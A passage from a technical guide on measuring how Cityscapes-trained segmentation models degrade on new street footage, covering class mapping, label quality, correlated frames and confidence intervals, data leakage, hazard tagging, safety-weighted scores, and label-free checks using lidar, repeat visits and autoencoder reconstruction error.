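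That shift may be hard to handle because its effect depends on an object's distance. By the projection formula, moving a camera one metre forward makes an object 5 m away look 25% taller, but an object 50 m away only 2% taller, so no single resizing or rotation can undo it. VR-Drive, a rival planner trained on artificially generated views from other camera positions, held up best under every change. These results concern planned paths, and the most harmful changes might be different for a segmentation model.

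## Building a labelled test set from new footage

Users who want to know how well a Cityscapes model performs on images from their own camera and roads have to label some of those images. These test sets are usually small, and a few early choices can shift the measured drop in performance by ten points or more for the same model.

### Objects outside the 19 classes

A Cityscapes model assigns every pixel one of 19 classes, even where none fits. Auto-rickshaws, which are three-wheeled motor taxis, are common on Indian streets, but Cityscapes has no class for them. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds a class for them, as well as classes for animals, billboards and kerbs. Anyone who scores a Cityscapes model on such footage has to decide which class to count as correct for an auto-rickshaw.

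Suppose a test set has 100,000 car pixels, of which a model finds 90,000, and 20,000 motorcycle pixels, of which it finds 16,000. The model also labels all 30,000 auto-rickshaw pixels as car, and makes no other false claims for either class. The IoU then depends on the rule for auto-rickshaws:

| Auto-rickshaws count as | Car IoU (%) | Motorcycle IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Void (left out of the score) | 90.0 | 80.0 |
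| Car | 92.3 | 80.0 |
| Motorcycle | 69.2 | 32.0 |

The model's output is the same in all three rows, but 19-class mIoU is 3.6 points lower under the last rule than under the first. *WildDash*, by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, uses the last rule, counting three-wheeled motor vehicles as motorcycles, or as trucks if their main purpose is transport. Leaving auto-rickshaws out is fairer, because the model had no chance to learn them, but the score then doesn't show how the model labels them. A separate figure can show this, such as the share of auto-rickshaw pixels that the model labels as any kind of vehicle.

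An unfamiliar object can also lower the score of a familiar class. In *Cross-Domain Semantic Segmentation on Inconsistent Taxonomy using VLMs*, Lim and Kim (2024) worked with a network that had learned from synthetic images without trains. Such networks tend to label the trains in Cityscapes as buses, and this one had an IoU of 61.9% for bus. Its bus IoU rose to 87.0% after Lim and Kim taught it three missing classes, including train.

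### Same name, different class

Datasets can use the same class name for different things. In *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels*, Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2021) found that pickups are labelled as truck in VIPER (images from a video game), car in Mapillary Vistas and van in ADE20K. Vistas also labels a car's windows as car, while VIPER labels them as whatever is visible through the glass. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) describes a "police vehicle" class in nuImages that covers objects Cityscapes would label as car or motorcycle.

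The written rules are not always reliable either. The rules of both Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas class pickups as trucks. But when Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues checked the vehicles by hand for *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, they found 2,654 pickups labelled as cars in Vistas and only 33 labelled as trucks. In Cityscapes, 12 pickups were labelled as cars. So it helps to look at labelled examples of each class before deciding how to map it.

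Software can draft the mapping between two class lists. *DynAlign* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose matches and then corrected them by hand, because a term like "guard rail" means a roadside barrier in one dataset and almost any protective fence in another.

### Labelling finer than needed

Merging two classes later takes a line of code, but splitting one means going back to the images. It is therefore safer to label new footage with more classes than the test needs. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues built a list of 80 classes for this purpose as part of WildDash 2, the much larger successor to WildDash. It combines the lists of Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas, IDD and the first WildDash, in three steps:

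- They took all the classes from the older lists and merged the duplicates.
- They split classes that straddle a boundary in another list. Vistas has one class for kerbs, for example, but Cityscapes counts some kerbs as sidewalk and others as terrain, so WildDash 2 has two kinds of kerb. It also separates manholes and cycle lanes on the road from those on the sidewalk.
- They added two new classes, pickup and van, because the older datasets mixed these vehicles up with cars and trucks.

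A user who labels new footage with the WildDash 2 list can relabel pickups as trucks, vans as cars and both kinds of kerb as the correct surface, then score a Cityscapes model by the Cityscapes rules. MSeg, another merged label list, reassigns whole objects without splitting their outlines.

Some models may have finer classes than the test set. For example, a network trained on Vistas separates lane markings from road. Bevandić and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the fine classes that belong to each test class, then choose the most probable test class. If a pixel gets 0.40 for sidewalk, 0.35 for road and 0.25 for lane marking, the most probable fine class is sidewalk, but adding lane marking to road gives road 0.60, so the pixel is labelled road.

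### Classes that one side lacks

Merging classes makes a test easier, because confusions within a merged class no longer count as errors. Varma and colleagues report that one network trained on Indian images scored 85.9% on IDD with 7 broad classes, 72.6% with 16 and 66.6% with 26.

Counting missing classes as zero can distort the mean even more. If a model averages 75% over 16 classes and the other three are missing, setting those three to zero gives a 19-class mean of 16 × 75 / 19 = 63%. In Lim and Kim's tables, one network scores 67.3% over 16 classes and 56.7% over 19 with the same predictions.

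A user should average the Cityscapes score and the new-footage score over the same classes, which means recomputing the Cityscapes score for that list. Otherwise, the difference in classes could cause part of the drop. Varma and colleagues used the 16 classes that IDD shares with Cityscapes. Their Cityscapes model scored 76% on Cityscapes and 34% on IDD, a drop of 42 points. A local reference model, trained on IDD's own labels, scored 70% on IDD, recovering 36 of those points and leaving a gap of 6.

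| Class | Cityscapes model on IDD (%) | Local reference on IDD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 72 | 92 |
| Car | 58 | 89 |
| Motorcycle | 47 | 80 |
| Person | 30 | 73 |
| Sidewalk | 22 | 68 |
| Bus | 19 | 78 |

Even with a shared list of classes, some definitions still differ. IDD has separate classes for the muddy ground beside many Indian roads, and Varma and colleagues observed that Cityscapes models often label this ground as road. That lowers the road score, even though the Cityscapes training labels don't make this distinction.

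Two classes that are hard to tell apart across datasets can be merged instead of dropped. *Time2General* (2026) merges truck and bus to get 15 classes that several street datasets share. A user also has to decide how to score pixels where the model predicts a class outside the shared list. Bevandić and colleagues change these predictions to void and count them as misses. Using the most probable class on the list instead would usually give a higher score.

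### How far two annotators agree

To check their labels, Cordts and colleagues had two different people annotate each of 30 images. The two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding pixels that either person had marked as unclear. These annotators worked under the same rules and quality control, so a new team will probably agree with Cityscapes less often. Such disagreements limit the score that even a perfect Cityscapes model could reach on the new test set.

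The ceiling on mIoU can be much lower than the pixel agreement, because most pixels lie inside large surfaces, where annotators agree, while most disagreements are about edges and small objects. If two people draw the same ten-pixel-wide pole but one outline sits a pixel further to the right, they share 9 columns out of 11, an IoU of 82%. Cityscapes also provides rough labels, which are an extreme case. They match the detailed labels on 97% of the pixels they cover, but *Semantic Segmentation with Scarce Data* (2018) reports an mIoU of only 47.8% for them against the detailed validation labels. The rough labels leave about a third of the pixels blank, and every blank counts as a miss.

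A better way to estimate the ceiling on a model's score is to have the new team label some Cityscapes images and score those labels as if a model had produced them. The IDD team trained its annotators in a similar way, having them relabel Cityscapes images and study the differences until more than 95% of their pixels matched the original labels. Computing mIoU as well as pixel agreement would show how much of a later drop in a model's score could come from differences in labelling.

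Faster labelling tools further limit how accurately a test set can measure a model. *Rethinking Interactive Image Segmentation* (2021) describes a tool that let a person label 98 Cityscapes images in under two hours, about 75 times as fast as the original procedure. The labels matched the official ones on 91.5% of pixels, which is about twice as many mismatches as between two careful annotators. That may be good enough for testing a model on the road surface, but probably not on poles and distant pedestrians.

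### Rough labels can hide a drop

Rough labels scored badly above as predictions. As ground truth they have the opposite effect and make a model look better than it is. Taran, Gordienko and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Ground Truth Annotation Quality on Performance of Semantic Image Segmentation*, ran a Cityscapes-trained PSPNet on images from three cities with detailed labels and three with rough ones:

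| Class | IoU with detailed labels (%) | IoU with rough labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 89 | 99 |
| Car | 85 | 95 |
| Traffic sign | 62 | 83 |
| Person | 50 | 78 |
| Traffic light | 33 | 63 |

Taran and colleagues suggest that rough outlines are closer to the simple shapes a network has learned. A likelier reason is that the rough labels leave out the edges of objects, where networks make many of their mistakes, and the score ignores unlabelled pixels. The two columns also come from different cities, so the labels alone don't explain the differences. Still, a user who compares a Cityscapes score from detailed labels with a new score from rough ones could miss a real drop of 20 points or more for people.

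The void label for unclear areas needs the same caution. In the detailed Cityscapes labels, 97.1% of pixels have a class. A team that leaves 15% of its pixels void has probably removed many of the hardest ones from the test.

Official labels contain mistakes too. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) describes software that flags suspicious areas for people to check. In Cityscapes, 231 of 400 flagged areas were real errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that rechecking the boxes around objects changed the Cityscapes labels only moderately but added many objects to KITTI.

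Correcting label errors in a new test set is useful, but checking only the places where the model disagrees with the label skews the result. Corrections found that way raise the model's score, while label errors that match the model's mistakes stay in. Checking a random sample of images avoids this.

### Frames from the same drive

A hundred frames from one drive contain far less information than a hundred frames from a hundred drives, because they share a street, a time of day, the weather and often the same parked cars. If each drive contributes m frames, and the scores of two frames from the same drive have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent frames by the factor

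design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Suppose a test set has 100 frames, 20 from each of five drives, and scores for frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the set estimates the average score about as precisely as 100 / 6.7, or about 15, independent frames would. If single-frame scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 8 points, compared with about 3 for 100 independent frames.

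Adding more frames from the same five drives hardly helps. With 100 frames from each drive, 500 in all, the set is still worth only about 16 independent frames, and the limit is 5 / 0.3, or about 17, however many frames are added. A set of 100 frames from 50 drives, two from each, is worth about 77 independent frames.

Spacing frames further apart lowers the correlation within a drive. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023) used a three-second threshold to remove repetitive frames from IDD-AW, IIIT's dataset of bad weather on Indian roads. A car travels about 40 m in three seconds at 50 km/h but doesn't move at a red light, so it also helps to set a minimum distance between frames.

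The choice of frames also affects what the test set contains. The IDD team sampled more densely at junctions and in crowded places, and Shaik and colleagues picked visually appealing frames with varied traffic. Like Cityscapes, such sets are busier than an ordinary drive, which by itself changes the IoU for people and vehicles. Sampling at fixed distances represents everyday use better but yields few examples of rare classes. One solution is to label both kinds of sample and report the results separately.

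### Margins of error from whole drives

The design effect applies to an average of single-frame scores. The standard mIoU adds up pixels over the whole set first, so its margin of error has to come from the bootstrap instead. For a test set of 40 drives, the software draws 40 drives at random, allowing repeats, and computes the mIoU from all their frames. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, it scores both on the same draws, so that an unusually hard drive affects both.

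Resampling single frames instead of whole drives makes the confidence interval too narrow, because neighbouring frames are correlated. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of video reconstruction, found that frame scores stayed correlated for about 6 frames in one recording and about 47 in another, so it computed its intervals by resampling blocks of neighbouring frames. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) takes a similar precaution with medical images, resampling 273 whole video sequences instead of the 681 images they contain.

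The method fails with very few drives. Five drives allow only 126 different draws, and repeating the draws adds no information about drives that were not recorded. The number of drives needed depends on the classes and on how much the drives differ. In medical imaging, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that the sample size needed for a reliable and precise interval ranged from tens to thousands.

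The Cityscapes score is also uncertain. The 500 validation images come from only three cities: 267 from Frankfurt, 174 from Münster and 59 from Lindau. Taran and colleagues measured an IoU of 38% for the person class in Lindau, against an average of 50% across the three cities. Three cities are too few to resample, so in practice the Cityscapes score has to be treated as fixed, which makes the margin of error on the drop somewhat too small.

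### Leaks into the local reference

Correlated frames cause a second problem when a user fine-tunes a model on some of the new images to get a local reference. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next frame of the same video in the test set, the model has practically seen the test image before. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) uses this case to explain data leakage. Random splits are also used in practice. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation.

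The leak raises the score of the local reference but not that of the unmodified Cityscapes model, which has trained on none of the new frames. This makes the avoidable part of the drop look larger than it is. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), mIoU fell by 5 to 9 points for every network when neighbouring images were kept together instead of split at random. The results also varied at least five times as much from one split to the next, so averaging over several splits gives a more reliable estimate. These were land-use images, and the effect on street footage may differ.

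Training on the first part of each recording and testing on the rest only partly prevents leakage between the training and test sets. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits in a task that separates surface colour from lighting. Image quality was 17.65 decibels when frames were split at random, 17.28 when they were split by time, and 16.16 when no scene appeared in both sets, so splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the score.

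Training data can still leak into the test set when the two come from separate drives, if those drives pass through the same streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) reports that some driving models correctly drew parts of a road map that no camera could see. Two of these models use only the current image, so they must have memorized the place during training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that all the road-mapping methods it tested scored much lower when the training and test places did not overlap.

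Overlap between training and test scenes does not always inflate scores. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset of laser scans from an Indian city, reports separate results for 180 test scenes that don't overlap with any training scene. With 12 classes, models scored 0.3 points higher on these scenes than on the overlapping ones, and with 21 classes they scored 0.1 points lower. The two groups of scenes came partly from different routes, which could have hidden a small effect. A user can run the same check by scoring the test frames from new streets separately.

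IDD and IDD-AW keep all the frames of a drive in the same set. This can leave a rare class almost entirely in one set, so IDD redrew the split several times until each of 30 classes had about 70% of its pixels in training, 10% in validation and 20% in test.

### Tagging frames by hazard

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues designed WildDash to help users find out which conditions cause a model trouble, which they can't learn from an overall drop in performance. They started from a general checklist of more than 1,000 things that can go wrong in computer vision, kept those that apply to single street images, and grouped them into ten hazards. The hazards are blur, covered roads (by snow, for example), lens distortion, a visible bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as rain or fog, a dirty or reflecting windscreen, and unusual variants of familiar objects. Then they collected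 dashcam frames and tagged each one as "none", "low" or "high" for every hazard.

A Cityscapes-trained network scored 63.8% on Cityscapes and 15.4% on the 141 ordinary frames of the hidden WildDash test. The same network trained on a similar number of Vistas images scored 27.4%. A user should expect a smaller drop on an ordinary drive, because WildDash's makers chose frames with at least one hazard.

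To measure the effect of a hazard, Zendel and colleagues compare the mIoU on frames with different tags:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

For a network trained on all the public Vistas images, overexposure had the largest impact. The mIoU was 32.2% without overexposure, 23.5% at the low level and 17.0% at the high level, so the impact was 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 47%. (The printed formula swaps "none" and "high", but this version reproduces the published values.) Underexposure came next at 34%, then a visible bonnet at 32%.

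The formula compares a minimum with a maximum, so it can show an impact where none exists. Frames with strong blur had the best score of the three groups, 32.8%, but the formula still assigns blur an impact of 8%.

WildDash 2 uses the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether a hazard affects a model's scores. The test pairs every frame that has the hazard with every frame that lacks it, and counts how often the frame without the hazard scores higher. If the hazard makes no difference, this should happen in about half the pairs. The p-value is the probability of getting a count at least this far from half if the hazard makes no difference. The test does not require the scores to follow a particular distribution, but it treats frames as independent, so if the frames come from only a few drives, it is better to compare one average per drive.

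The WildDash 2 results use panoptic quality, a score that also requires the model to separate individual objects. The following figures are relative losses for a network trained on Vistas, and for the same network after further training on a mix of Vistas and WildDash 2 images:

| Hazard | Loss (%) | p-value | Loss after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered road | 46.6 | 0.0002 | 21.0 |
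| Particles | 30.0 | 0.0007 | 14.8 |
| Windscreen | 28.7 | 0.0015 | 26.3 |
| Underexposure | 28.4 | 0.0003 | 11.0 |
| Blur | 22.6 | 0.0028 | 15.5 |
| Overexposure | 15.7 | 0.0060 | 6.7 |
| Unusual variants | 12.3 | 0.1502 | 6.1 |
| Bonnet | 8.8 | 0.0694 | 6.3 |
| Occlusion | 3.3 | 0.0202 | 2.6 |
| Distortion | 0.0 | 0.0967 | 0.0 |

Seven of the ten losses are significant at the usual 5% level before the further training. Running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, however, and only the first five losses are still significant with a limit of 0.5% for each test. Just 0.1% of the frames have a high level of distortion, so little can be concluded from the lack of a clear result for it. Further training roughly halved most of the losses but hardly changed the one from dirty or reflecting windscreens.

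These comparisons do not isolate causes, because an image of a snow-covered road may also show a country or a sky unlike those in the network's training data. They still show a user which conditions to investigate first, and the tags can be used to estimate a score for everyday driving. If clean frames average 60% and overexposed ones 30%, a test set with equal numbers of both averages 45%, but a route on which 5% of frames are overexposed and the rest are clean would average 58.5%. This calculation works only with scores computed for each frame and then averaged, as in WildDash.

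Finding hazardous frames takes a lot of manual searching. Zendel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to suggest candidate frames, which cut the effort to about a tenth for six of the hazards.

### Images the model should refuse

The first WildDash test also has 15 images that a good model should mark partly or wholly as void, including an aquarium, a close-up of a white wall and a street scene turned upside down. WildDash 2 has 144 such images among its 776 hidden ones. A pixel counts as correct if the model marks it as void or gives it the best available label, so a model that correctly labels the upside-down street also gets credit. In the first test, the Cityscapes network scored 7.2% on these images, and the network trained on all the public Vistas images scored 27.4%.

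WildDash responds in its FAQ to the objection that these tests are unfair. The reply is that the benchmark measures robustness rather than performance under the best conditions, that every entry faces the same rules, and that the refusal images count for only 18.6% of the final average, which is their share of the test. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues add the stronger argument that ordinary scores reward guessing, because a wrong label lowers the score no more than declining to give one, whereas a real vehicle needs to detect when its vision has failed.

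The objection still partly applies to a Cityscapes model, which has no void class and so cannot refuse to label a pixel. WildDash suggests a crude remedy, which is to mark a pixel as void if the model's highest probability falls below a threshold. The same threshold must apply to all images, and void pixels count as errors on ordinary frames, so a high threshold lowers the score there. The model's probabilities may not be good enough to reveal unknown objects, but that is a separate question. When measuring a drop in performance, it is best to report refusal images separately, since the Cityscapes validation set contains nothing like them.

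### Weighing errors by their danger

In mIoU, labelling a truck as a bus costs the truck class as much as labelling it as road, although only the second mistake could make a car drive into it. Shaik and colleagues designed the Safe mIoU for IDD-AW to reflect the difference. It relies on IDD's class tree, in which similar classes share a branch. The distance d between two classes is half the number of steps from one to the other through the tree. Truck and bus are at distance 1, and sidewalk and motorcycle at distance 3. The score for class c is

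safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σ (d(c, s) / n) · |G_c ∩ P_s| / |G_c ∪ P_c|

where G_c is the set of pixels that really belong to class c, P_s the set that the model labels as s, and n the number of levels in the tree. For important classes, such as people, vehicles and roadside objects, the sum runs over all wrong classes s. For the rest, it runs only over the important ones, so mistaking a tree for a person costs extra but mistaking it for sky doesn't.

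Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 truck pixels right, labels the other 20 as bus, and labels nothing else as truck. Its IoU for truck is 80%. With four levels, its safe IoU is 80 − (1/4) × 20 = 75%. If it instead gets 80 of 100 motorcycle pixels right and labels the other 20 as sidewalk, the safe IoU is 80 − (3/4) × 20 = 65%.

For a network trained on IDD-AW itself, the mean fell from 64% to 51%, or to 60% with only people, animals and vehicles as important classes. Some classes lost much more than others:

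| Class | IoU (%) | Safe IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 95 | 92 |
| Car | 85 | 81 |
| Person | 76 | 64 |
| Traffic light | 52 | 27 |
| Sidewalk | 48 | 16 |
| Bicycle | 5 | −22 |

The tree measures how similar classes are in meaning, which is only a rough guide to danger. Like mIoU, the score favours large, close objects. Small details of the tree can also affect the score, and Shaik and colleagues are inconsistent about one of them, giving the distance between person and rider as 1 in one place and 2 in another. Anyone who uses the score should publish the tree with it.

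A network trained on Cityscapes scored 83% on Cityscapes and 46% on IDD-AW by ordinary mIoU, while a network trained on IDD-AW scored 64% on IDD-AW. Part of the 37-point drop may come from the class list, since Shaik and colleagues mention IDD-AW's larger label set when they explain the low score of another network, trained on ACDC. The published safe scores are all for networks trained on IDD-AW, so a user who wants to know whether a Cityscapes model's dangerous errors grow faster than its ordinary ones would have to compute the safe score on both the Cityscapes and the new images, using the same class tree.

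### What to report with a drop

Other people can interpret a drop only if they can tell which of these choices lie behind it. A report should state:

- the model weights, the image size and any averaging over several scales, which must be the same for both scores
- the classes in the average, the mapping from the new labels, and the treatment of objects and predictions that have no counterpart. *3DLabelProp* (2025) writes the class list and the test set into the symbol for mIoU itself, so that nobody can compare two different averages by accident
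- the IoU of each class, with the number of drives in which the class appears
- who labelled the images and by which rules, the share of void pixels, and the mIoU between two annotators
- the number of drives and frames, the rule for choosing frames, and an interval from redrawing whole drives
- how the training and test images for the local reference were kept apart, by drive and by place
- how many models or settings the user tried on the test images before choosing one. WildDash allows each participant only three submissions, to prevent tuning on the test

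With made-up numbers, the main result might read: "The model scored 79% on the Cityscapes validation images and 55% on 240 frames from 60 drives, averaged over the same 17 classes. The drop is 24 points, with a 95% interval of 20 to 28."

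## Testing on new footage without hand-made labels

The Cityscapes annotators needed more than an hour and a half per image. At that pace, one person would need about nine working weeks to label a test set of 240 frames. Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues (2019) estimate in *A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation* that the 18,000 training images of Mapillary Vistas took 28,200 hours to label, which is nearly the same pace. Anyone testing a model in every season, at every hour and on every stretch of road would have to repeat this work for each condition. Less laborious checks replace the hand-made labels with a second sensor, a second visit to the same place, generated images, a second network or the model's own output. These checks are mostly better at detecting a drop in performance than at measuring it.

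### Finding the road with lidar

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so the shadows and glare that mislead a camera hardly affect it. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, used one to check a network's road labels around the University of Sydney. They drove the same route every week for six months in the electric car whose side cameras came up earlier, and used only the front camera for this test. Their software finds the road as follows:

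1. It takes the six rings of lidar points that cover the ground ahead of the car.
2. On each ring, it starts where the car is about to drive. That spot must be free road, because the car completed the route without a collision.
3. It moves outwards along the ring and compares neighbouring points. Where the angle between two of them exceeds a threshold, it assumes a kerb or an obstacle and ends the road there.
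4. A single scan is sparse and has no points in the first two metres ahead of the car. The software therefore adds 20 earlier scans and 5 later ones, about two and a half seconds of driving, and uses the car's motion sensors to line them up.
5. It projects all these points into the image, where they cover about two thirds of the visible road.

The score for an image is

road score = lidar road points that the network labels as road / all lidar road points

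This score is the recall for the nearer part of the road, so it doesn't drop when a network labels the pavement as road. Zhou and colleagues noticed false positives for road in strong shadow and in an underground car park, but their score can't count them. A user could detect some false positives by also counting the lidar points beyond the kerb that the network labels as road.

The lidar reference can also be wrong. If a pedestrian steps onto a spot that the lidar scanned as empty road two seconds earlier, the check counts the correct label "person" as a mistake. The software may also extend the road area past its real edge where a driveway meets the road without a kerb.

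Newer software can find the ground more reliably. *TerraSeg* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 22 million scans from 15 types of lidar, with no human labels. Because ground includes sidewalks and grass as well as road, such a model could reveal that a network has labelled a wall as road, but not that it has labelled a sidewalk as road.

### Shadows, low sun and weak spots

These tests again used the Cityscapes-trained ENet, which the team had fine-tuned on its older, mostly cloudy campus images. The results therefore show how light and place affect a locally adapted model. They do not show how much performance would drop for an unchanged Cityscapes model, though a user could run the same check on one.

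Zhou and colleagues looked through many of the segmented images to interpret the scores. Results above 95% were generally acceptable. Errors were easy to see between 85% and 90%, and images below 85% usually contained a serious failure.

They sorted the drives by image quality into good (mostly cloudy days), poorly exposed (harsh sun, with overexposed patches in most images) and direct sunlight (a low sun shining into the lens). Images scoring below 90% were far more common in the second and third groups, with the exception of one week's drive. The team also compared three drives with different amounts of shadow:

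- With almost no shadow, scores clustered near 100%, and many images were above 98%.
- With moderate shadow, the peak moved down to about 96%.
- With strong shadow, there were two peaks, a large one above 95% and a smaller one around 84%.

A single average would be misleading here because of the second peak. Most images in strong shadow were fine, and the failures came from particular places, such as partly shaded road under trees.

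Each score has a GPS position, so the team could map where the network performed poorly. Scores were higher on the parts of the route where they had collected the training images. Scores were low at the entrance and exit of the underground car park, where the light changes faster than the camera can adjust, and there was no GPS signal inside. The team also mapped the effect of training with randomly brightened and darkened images, and one problem area had clearly fewer low scores. This supports the gain they had measured on 40 hand-labelled images, but recall would also rise if the new training merely made the network more likely to label things as road.

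### ENet against Bonnet

Zhou and colleagues also compared ENet with Bonnet, another fast network. They first trained both on Cityscapes with its classes merged into 12:

| Result on Cityscapes | ENet | Bonnet |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU (%) | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Average class accuracy (%) | 82.9 | 91.7 |
| Accuracy for road (%) | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Images per second | 27 | 26 |

On these figures, a user would choose Bonnet. The team then fine-tuned both networks on the campus images and ran the lidar check on four of the weekly drives:

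| Drive in 2018 | Image quality | Shadow | ENet (%) | Bonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, 09:19 | Direct sunlight | Strong | 93.81 | 93.05 |
| 18 June, 11:01 | Good | None | 94.23 | 93.72 |
| 10 July, 14:14 | Poor exposure | Strong | 91.22 | 92.70 |
| 17 July, 14:14 | Poor exposure | Strong | 90.12 | 90.40 |

Each network won two drives, by between 0.3 and 1.5 points. Averaged over all four, they are 0.1 points apart.

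Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best network depends on the conditions, and that Bonnet performs better on bright days and in strong shadows. The 4 June drive contradicts the second claim, because ENet performed best on it despite strong shadows and sun in the lens. The two drives on which Bonnet performed best were both poorly exposed afternoon drives, but two are too few to establish a pattern.

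The contrast with Cityscapes is also weaker than it looks. The lidar check covers only the road class, on which the two networks scored almost the same on Cityscapes. Bonnet's lead there came from other classes. That lead also shrinks from nearly 9 points in class accuracy to 1.6 points in mIoU, probably because Bonnet makes more false positives, which the lidar check would not penalise.

Rankings can nevertheless change a lot from one recording to the next. *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains* (2025) compares 40 methods for separating moving objects from the background on 53 videos. It uses Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings from two videos agree. This is the share of method pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was about 0.25, so the ranking from one video puts two methods in the right order on another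 about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task is different from segmentation, but the result is a reason not to choose a model based on a single drive.

### One place in two seasons

If a network labels a building correctly in summer but gives it a different label in snow, the second label is wrong. Larsson and colleagues built two collections of image pairs for such comparisons, one from twelve months of driving in Pittsburgh and one from twelve months in Oxford.

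For each drive, they took a three-dimensional point cloud of the surroundings, computed from the photographs in Pittsburgh and measured by lidar in Oxford. They placed all the clouds in one coordinate system and paired points from different seasons that were each other's nearest neighbours. They kept a pair only if the distance between its points was less than 1% of the distance to the camera, or 10 cm for a wall 10 m away. Finally, they found where each pair appears in the two photographs. A typical image pair from Pittsburgh has about 16,000 matched points.

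A user can measure agreement as the share of matched points that get the same class in both seasons. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because a network that labels grass as sidewalk all year agrees with itself perfectly. But the measure becomes more informative if some labelled images exist from the easier season. Let a be the network's accuracy at the matched points in that season and A the agreement. If the matches are sound, the accuracy b in the harder season must satisfy

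a + A − 1 ≤ b ≤ 1 − |a − A|

Suppose the network labels 95% of the points correctly in summer, and its winter labels match its summer labels at 80% of the points. Its winter accuracy must then be between 75% and 85%, which we can work out without hand-made winter labels. It is 75% if the 5% of points that were wrong in summer get the same wrong labels in winter. It is 85% if all the matching labels are right and the network also labels that 5% correctly in winter.

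Larsson and colleagues used the pairs for training and did not measure whether agreement predicts mIoU, but their results give indirect evidence that disagreement marks real errors. Rewarding a network for consistent labels raised its mIoU from 73.6% to 79.3% on labelled Pittsburgh images and from 45.8% to as much as 55.4% on Oxford ones. They had to add 66 roughly labelled images from Pittsburgh and 40 from Oxford to keep the network from achieving consistency by giving every pixel the same class.

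Agreement between visits can't test how well a model recognises people and vehicles, because they move. Larsson and colleagues removed these eight classes, and the point clouds contain no sky, so 10 of the 19 Cityscapes classes remain. The method also needs accurate camera positions for every drive. Checking positions and adding some matches by hand took about 30 hours per collection, roughly the time needed to label 20 images in full.

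### Reconstruction error as an alarm

All the checks so far need a second sensor or a second visit. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, 2020) uses only the images. Its method relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Training on Cityscapes makes the autoencoder good at rebuilding Cityscapes images, so if it rebuilds a new image poorly, that suggests the image differs from those in Cityscapes.

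The quality of the rebuilt image is its peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared error of the pixel values. A PSNR of 28 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 10 brightness levels out of 255, and 21 dB to about 23.

To compare two sets of images, Löhdefink and colleagues draw a histogram of the PSNR values in each and compute the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, as if they were heaps of soil. If every new image scored 7 dB lower than before, the distance would be 7 dB. They call this distance the domain mismatch. For an autoencoder and a small segmentation network, both trained on Cityscapes, the results were as follows:

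| Images | PSNR (dB) | Mismatch (dB) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.6 | 0.0 | 81.2 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.2 | 1.3 | 66.7 |
| BDD100K, validation | 21.3 | 8.3 | 26.7 |
| BDD100K, training | 21.0 | 8.5 | 23.1 |
| KITTI | 20.1 | 9.4 | 51.1 |

The mismatch works as an alarm. The team suggests a threshold of twice the mismatch of the validation images, here 2.6 dB, and the American and Karlsruhe images are both far above it. But it doesn't reliably measure the size of the drop. KITTI has the largest mismatch, yet the segmentation network loses only 15.6 points there, compared with 40 on the BDD100K validation images. An autoencoder reacts to anything unusual in an image, including differences that don't matter for segmentation.

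Löhdefink and colleagues report a τ of 0.6 between PSNR and mIoU, which they call strong. With only five sets of images, a random order would give a τ of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. When they trained both networks on BDD100K instead, τ was 0.8, but KITTI was again out of order. Its mismatch was about five times that of the Cityscapes validation images (3.8 dB against 0.7 dB), yet the segmentation network scored 44% on both.

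The autoencoder may also fail to flag some night images on which the segmentation network fails, because pixel errors tend to be small when an image is mostly black or blurred. The comparison does not separate the night images in BDD100K from the rest, so it can't show whether this happens.

The same group later turned to predicting a score for each image. In *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*, Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2022) report the best results among methods that use only images, on both KITTI and Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, their method also beat one that uses lidar as well as images. In *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär and colleagues (2023) found that the reconstruction measure with the highest correlation doesn't always give the best predictions. This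 can happen because estimates can correlate perfectly with the true scores and still be wrong, for example if they are always 20 points too high.

### Test images from a generator

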